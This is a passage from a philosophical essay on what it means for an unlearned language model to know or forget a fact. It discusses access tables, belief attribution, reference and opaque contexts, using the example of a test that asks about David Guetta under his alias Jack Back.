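Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use the idea to describe what someone knows. They start with a hacker in the early 1980s who has only a phone number and wants the name that goes with it. He would have prized a reverse phone book, which lists entries by number. It contains exactly the same information as the ordinary book, but he can find the name at once instead of searching hundreds of pages.

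Human memory can also work in only one direction. For example, a man called Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Saying simply that Jack does or doesn't believe that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden wouldn't tell us that he can answer one question but not the other.

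Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what Jack knows has to mention how someone asks for it. They use an access table, which lists kinds of situation and the information available in each. For the hypothetical model that has unlearned Guetta's occupation, the table might look like this:

| Kind of question | Information available |
|---|---|
| Occupation, asked about "David Guetta" | he is not a DJ |
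| Occupation, asked about "Jack Back" | he is a DJ |
| Nationality, asked about "David Guetta" | he is French |
| Whether the two names co-refer | they do |
| Occupation, asked about "David Guetta", with four options | he is probably a DJ |

Each row makes sense by itself, and the contradiction appears only if we try to combine them.

The last row differs from the first in how the model has to answer. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a visual recognition disorder who faces a slot cut at an angle. She can't say how it slopes or hold a card at the same angle, but when asked to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly straight away. A model that can pick "DJ" from a list but not produce it unaided has a similar limitation, although the cause is presumably different.

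The description "it both knows and doesn't know" leaves out which name elicits the fact, but the table includes it. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless man. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, but they would act differently. Similarly, one unlearned model might give Guetta's occupation only when asked about him by his alias, and another only when asked by his usual name. A developer would have to repair them differently.

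This approach overlaps with the older accounts. Elga and Rayo point out that ways of thinking about a proposition can serve the same purpose as the rows of a table, so Salmon's guises could describe the first two rows above. A table has the advantage of including a question's format as easily as the name used in it.

### How much has to disappear

Elga and Rayo think the relation between a table and a belief is too messy for any simple principle, and they reject the rule that the model believes Guetta is a DJ if that information appears in at least one row. As a rough guide, they suggest that someone believes something if the table predicts enough of what people normally expect from a person with that belief.

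A model that answers "DJ" only when asked about David Guetta by one obscure nickname may not count as knowing what he does. But that answer still breaks the developer's promise to the man who asked for the removal. It is therefore sensible to require that an unlearned model fail to give the fact under any name, even if this is a poor definition of not knowing it.

An access table also doesn't show whether the model has separate links or a shared representation. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that belief fragments and mental files have different functions. A mental file is much like a notion in Crimmins and Perry's sense. Two files with different contents could produce the same table as one file that the model can no longer access for some questions.

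### Does a row for every prompt explain anything?

One objection is that a tester could give each prompt its own row. The table would then always be right about the prompts she had tried, but it would only record the model's answers to them.

Elga and Rayo respond that a good table has enough rows to capture how the person behaves, but few enough to describe the behaviour systematically. Suppose a tester uses four names, three wordings and three answer formats, which makes 36 combinations. If the wordings make little difference, 12 rows are enough. If the three aliases also give similar results, she needs only six rows, with one for the usual name and one for the aliases in each format.

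The smaller table is falsifiable. The tester can fill it in using questions about occupation and birthplace, then check whether it predicts the model's answers about nationality, or under an alias she hasn't tried. If it does, she has found a pattern, but if every new prompt needs a new row, she hasn't and shouldn't attribute the results to the names.

Norby has a stronger objection. Defenders of fragments say that a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But their only account of what makes a fragment active is that the person acts on the beliefs in it, so their rule amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. They could instead list the circumstances that bring out each belief, but then they could predict behavior from the list alone and wouldn't need fragments.

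Norby also doubts that fragments match any real divisions in the mind, since different cues can bring out different memories from a single system. For example, someone may remember the capital of Oregon only after seeing the letters "Sal", though they store Salem in the same way as other capitals.

I think Norby is right that "the Jack Back fragment was active" doesn't explain why the model said "DJ". But Elga and Rayo don't claim that it does. They compare access tables to ordinary theories of rational choice, which assign degrees of belief without describing the brain. A table can predict when a model will leak a fact, which is what a developer most needs to know, but explaining why it leaks requires studying the model's internals.

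### Whether models have beliefs at all

Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or hoping that something is the case. Chalmers argues that researchers will need such attitudes to understand AI systems, because it matters whether a system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as a goal. Beliefs and desires normally require a mind, and people disagree about whether AI systems have minds. He therefore proposes generalised attitudes, which include a system's models, goals and probabilities and don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

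Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active now from those a person holds all the time, even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the first kind would be in the activations and the second in the weights. Unlearning targets the second kind, but an alias test provides only the model's answers to particular prompts, so the tester has to infer from them what is in the weights.

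In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different responses, some of which were estimates of how likely something was and others decisions, such as whether to take a bet on it.

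They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number, $z$, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, they assumed that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that kind of decision and $\beta_j$ is positive. For example, a bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. With $\alpha_j = \ln 4$ and $\beta_j = 1$, a model with $z = 0.2$ takes the bet half the time, and one with $z = 0.5$ takes it 80% of the time.

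For the most capable models, a single number for each case, inferred from some responses, predicted the other responses well. These numbers put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for small models, which also tended to respond differently when the same choice appeared as a bet. Using a second number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

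Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, but they don't claim to settle whether the models really have them. Their cases supplied the evidence in the prompt and asked about something uncertain. None of the cases tested facts stored in the weights, unlearned models or different names for the same person.

Their method could still help with an alias test. The tester would ask about each fact in many formats under both names, then check whether a single number predicts all the answers. If one number works before unlearning but each name needs its own afterwards, the model no longer behaves as if it had a single belief about the fact. If even two numbers predict badly, belief may be the wrong way to describe what is left. The test would also give the access table some of the predictive power that Norby finds missing.

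In another experiment, they had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model that reasons before answering may therefore say "DJ" on one run and not on another, and saying "the model knows" hides this difference.

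### A sceptical view

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only because speakers intend something by them. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention decides whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models' outputs have no meaning, because models only learn to predict tokens and so have no such intentions. They also deny that a model consults any beliefs about the world when it answers, pointing out that random sampling can make it give inconsistent answers to the same question.

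One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true when the token enters the model, but the layers then add information from earlier words. Sakata and colleagues also found that hidden states for different names of the same thing tend to cluster together, which is hard to explain if the model represents only the strings. None of this evidence shows that a model has intentions, so it doesn't refute their main argument.

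But the person who asked for unlearning has little reason to care who is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. Someone who asks about Jack Back and reads "DJ" has learned what Guetta does, whether or not the model meant anything by it.

### Whether the names refer to anyone

The alias test assumes that "Jack Back" refers to David Guetta. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a name that a model produces can refer to a person, given that the model has had no direct contact with that person.

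They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to walk through sand in a pattern that looks like the sentence. In the other, a student called Luke reads it in a short, unreliable article and sends it to a friend. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result.

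Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't connect the name to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the name still refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. A model trained on text from that community might refer to him in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model counts as a member of the community, and mention another proposal on which its words could refer even if it doesn't.

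Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person calls the aardvark, the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a very slight intention of this kind may be necessary, and they don't claim to know whether models can have it.

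If the community fixes what names refer to, a tester can legitimately replace "David Guetta" with "Jack Back" in a question whether or not the model has beliefs. The model's own words don't even need to refer to anything. The tester belongs to the community and writes both questions, so they are about the same man.

Reference matters more when judging the model's mistakes. After concept redirection, one model gave *The Art of the Deal* as Stephen King's first novel. If the model's beliefs determined what the name refers to, one could argue that it was now using "Stephen King" to talk about Donald Trump. If the history of the name determines this, the answer is a false statement about King, just as Luke's message is a false statement about Peano. On this historical view, a model could also lose every fact about a person and still refer to him by name.

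### Whether models understand Lois

An unlearned model may behave somewhat like Lois, whether or not it understands sentences about her. It could correctly explain why Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies and still give Guetta's occupation under only one of his names.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same meaning wherever it can occur. Earlier work had proved that a system could in principle learn to compare meanings in any strongly transparent language if it could query which expressions mean the same. Wu and colleagues proved that this guarantee doesn't cover a language with opaque contexts, if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts.

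The proof is short. Let $l$ be "Lois believes", $r$ be "is a hero", and $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent". Write $m(x)$ for the meaning of $x$, and let $f$ be the rule that combines meanings. If the language were strongly transparent, each part would keep its usual meaning inside the sentence. The two names mean the same by themselves, so $m(e_1) = m(e_2)$, and therefore

$$m(l\,e_1\,r) = f\big(m(l), m(e_1), m(r)\big) = f\big(m(l), m(e_2), m(r)\big) = m(l\,e_2\,r)$$

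The two sentences about Lois would then have the same meaning. But in an opaque context they don't, so the language can't be strongly transparent.

The proof assumes that the two names mean the same thing on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could give the names different meanings from the start, as Frege might, and then the example wouldn't count against transparency. The theorem also shows only that the earlier guarantee doesn't apply, not that a model can't learn English.

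To see how much transparency matters, Wu and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal representations whether two formulas had the same value. For a model built like GPT-2, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time. When some symbols could reverse the meaning of others elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

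For English, they used two older models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, and paired names with descriptions. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she may not know that Gagarin went into space. The classifier could sort such pairs just by spotting verbs like "wants". To prevent this, the researchers joined a sentence of each kind with "and", then replaced the name in only one half. The percentages of right answers were:

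| Sentence pairs | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Joined sentences, equivalent | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| Joined sentences, not equivalent | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Joined sentences, overall | 50.4 | 51.0 |

Once the shortcut was gone, the classifier did no better than guessing. Training the models themselves further on up to 10,000 examples didn't help. With enough more examples, accuracy came close to 100%, though Wu and colleagues caution that the models may have found another shortcut.

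These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are much larger and can be asked about Lois directly. The labels are also open to dispute, because "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" has a *de re* reading on which the two sentences are equivalent. Wu and colleagues themselves expect that people without training would often judge such pairs equivalent.

### Reading the test as a claim about access

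A tester can avoid most of these disputes by reporting only which questions get the model to give Guetta's occupation, without claiming that the model knows or has forgotten it. This report is enough to establish a leak, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs or whether its words refer.

The narrower claim makes the Lois example almost unnecessary. The tester still relies on the transparent sentence "Jack Back is a DJ" for her answer key, but she no longer needs an opaque report about what the model knows. She only observes that the model's answers differ between names, as she might observe that they differ between free-response and multiple-choice questions.

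The tester also gives up any direct claim that the model has forgotten the fact. If someone asked Jack only who lives in 23-H and the question didn't bring out the name, they would be wrong to conclude that he had forgotten it. To predict that the model will also fail to give the fact under a name she hasn't tried, the tester needs either a pattern that has already held for new names or evidence about what information the model still contains.

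Finally, access doesn't depend on where an answer comes from. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only about quick delivery, not whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one on demand. Likewise, a model has access to Guetta's occupation if it can promptly produce it, whether it stored the fact or worked it out from others. But a researcher testing whether an unlearning method removed the fact has to distinguish between these two cases.
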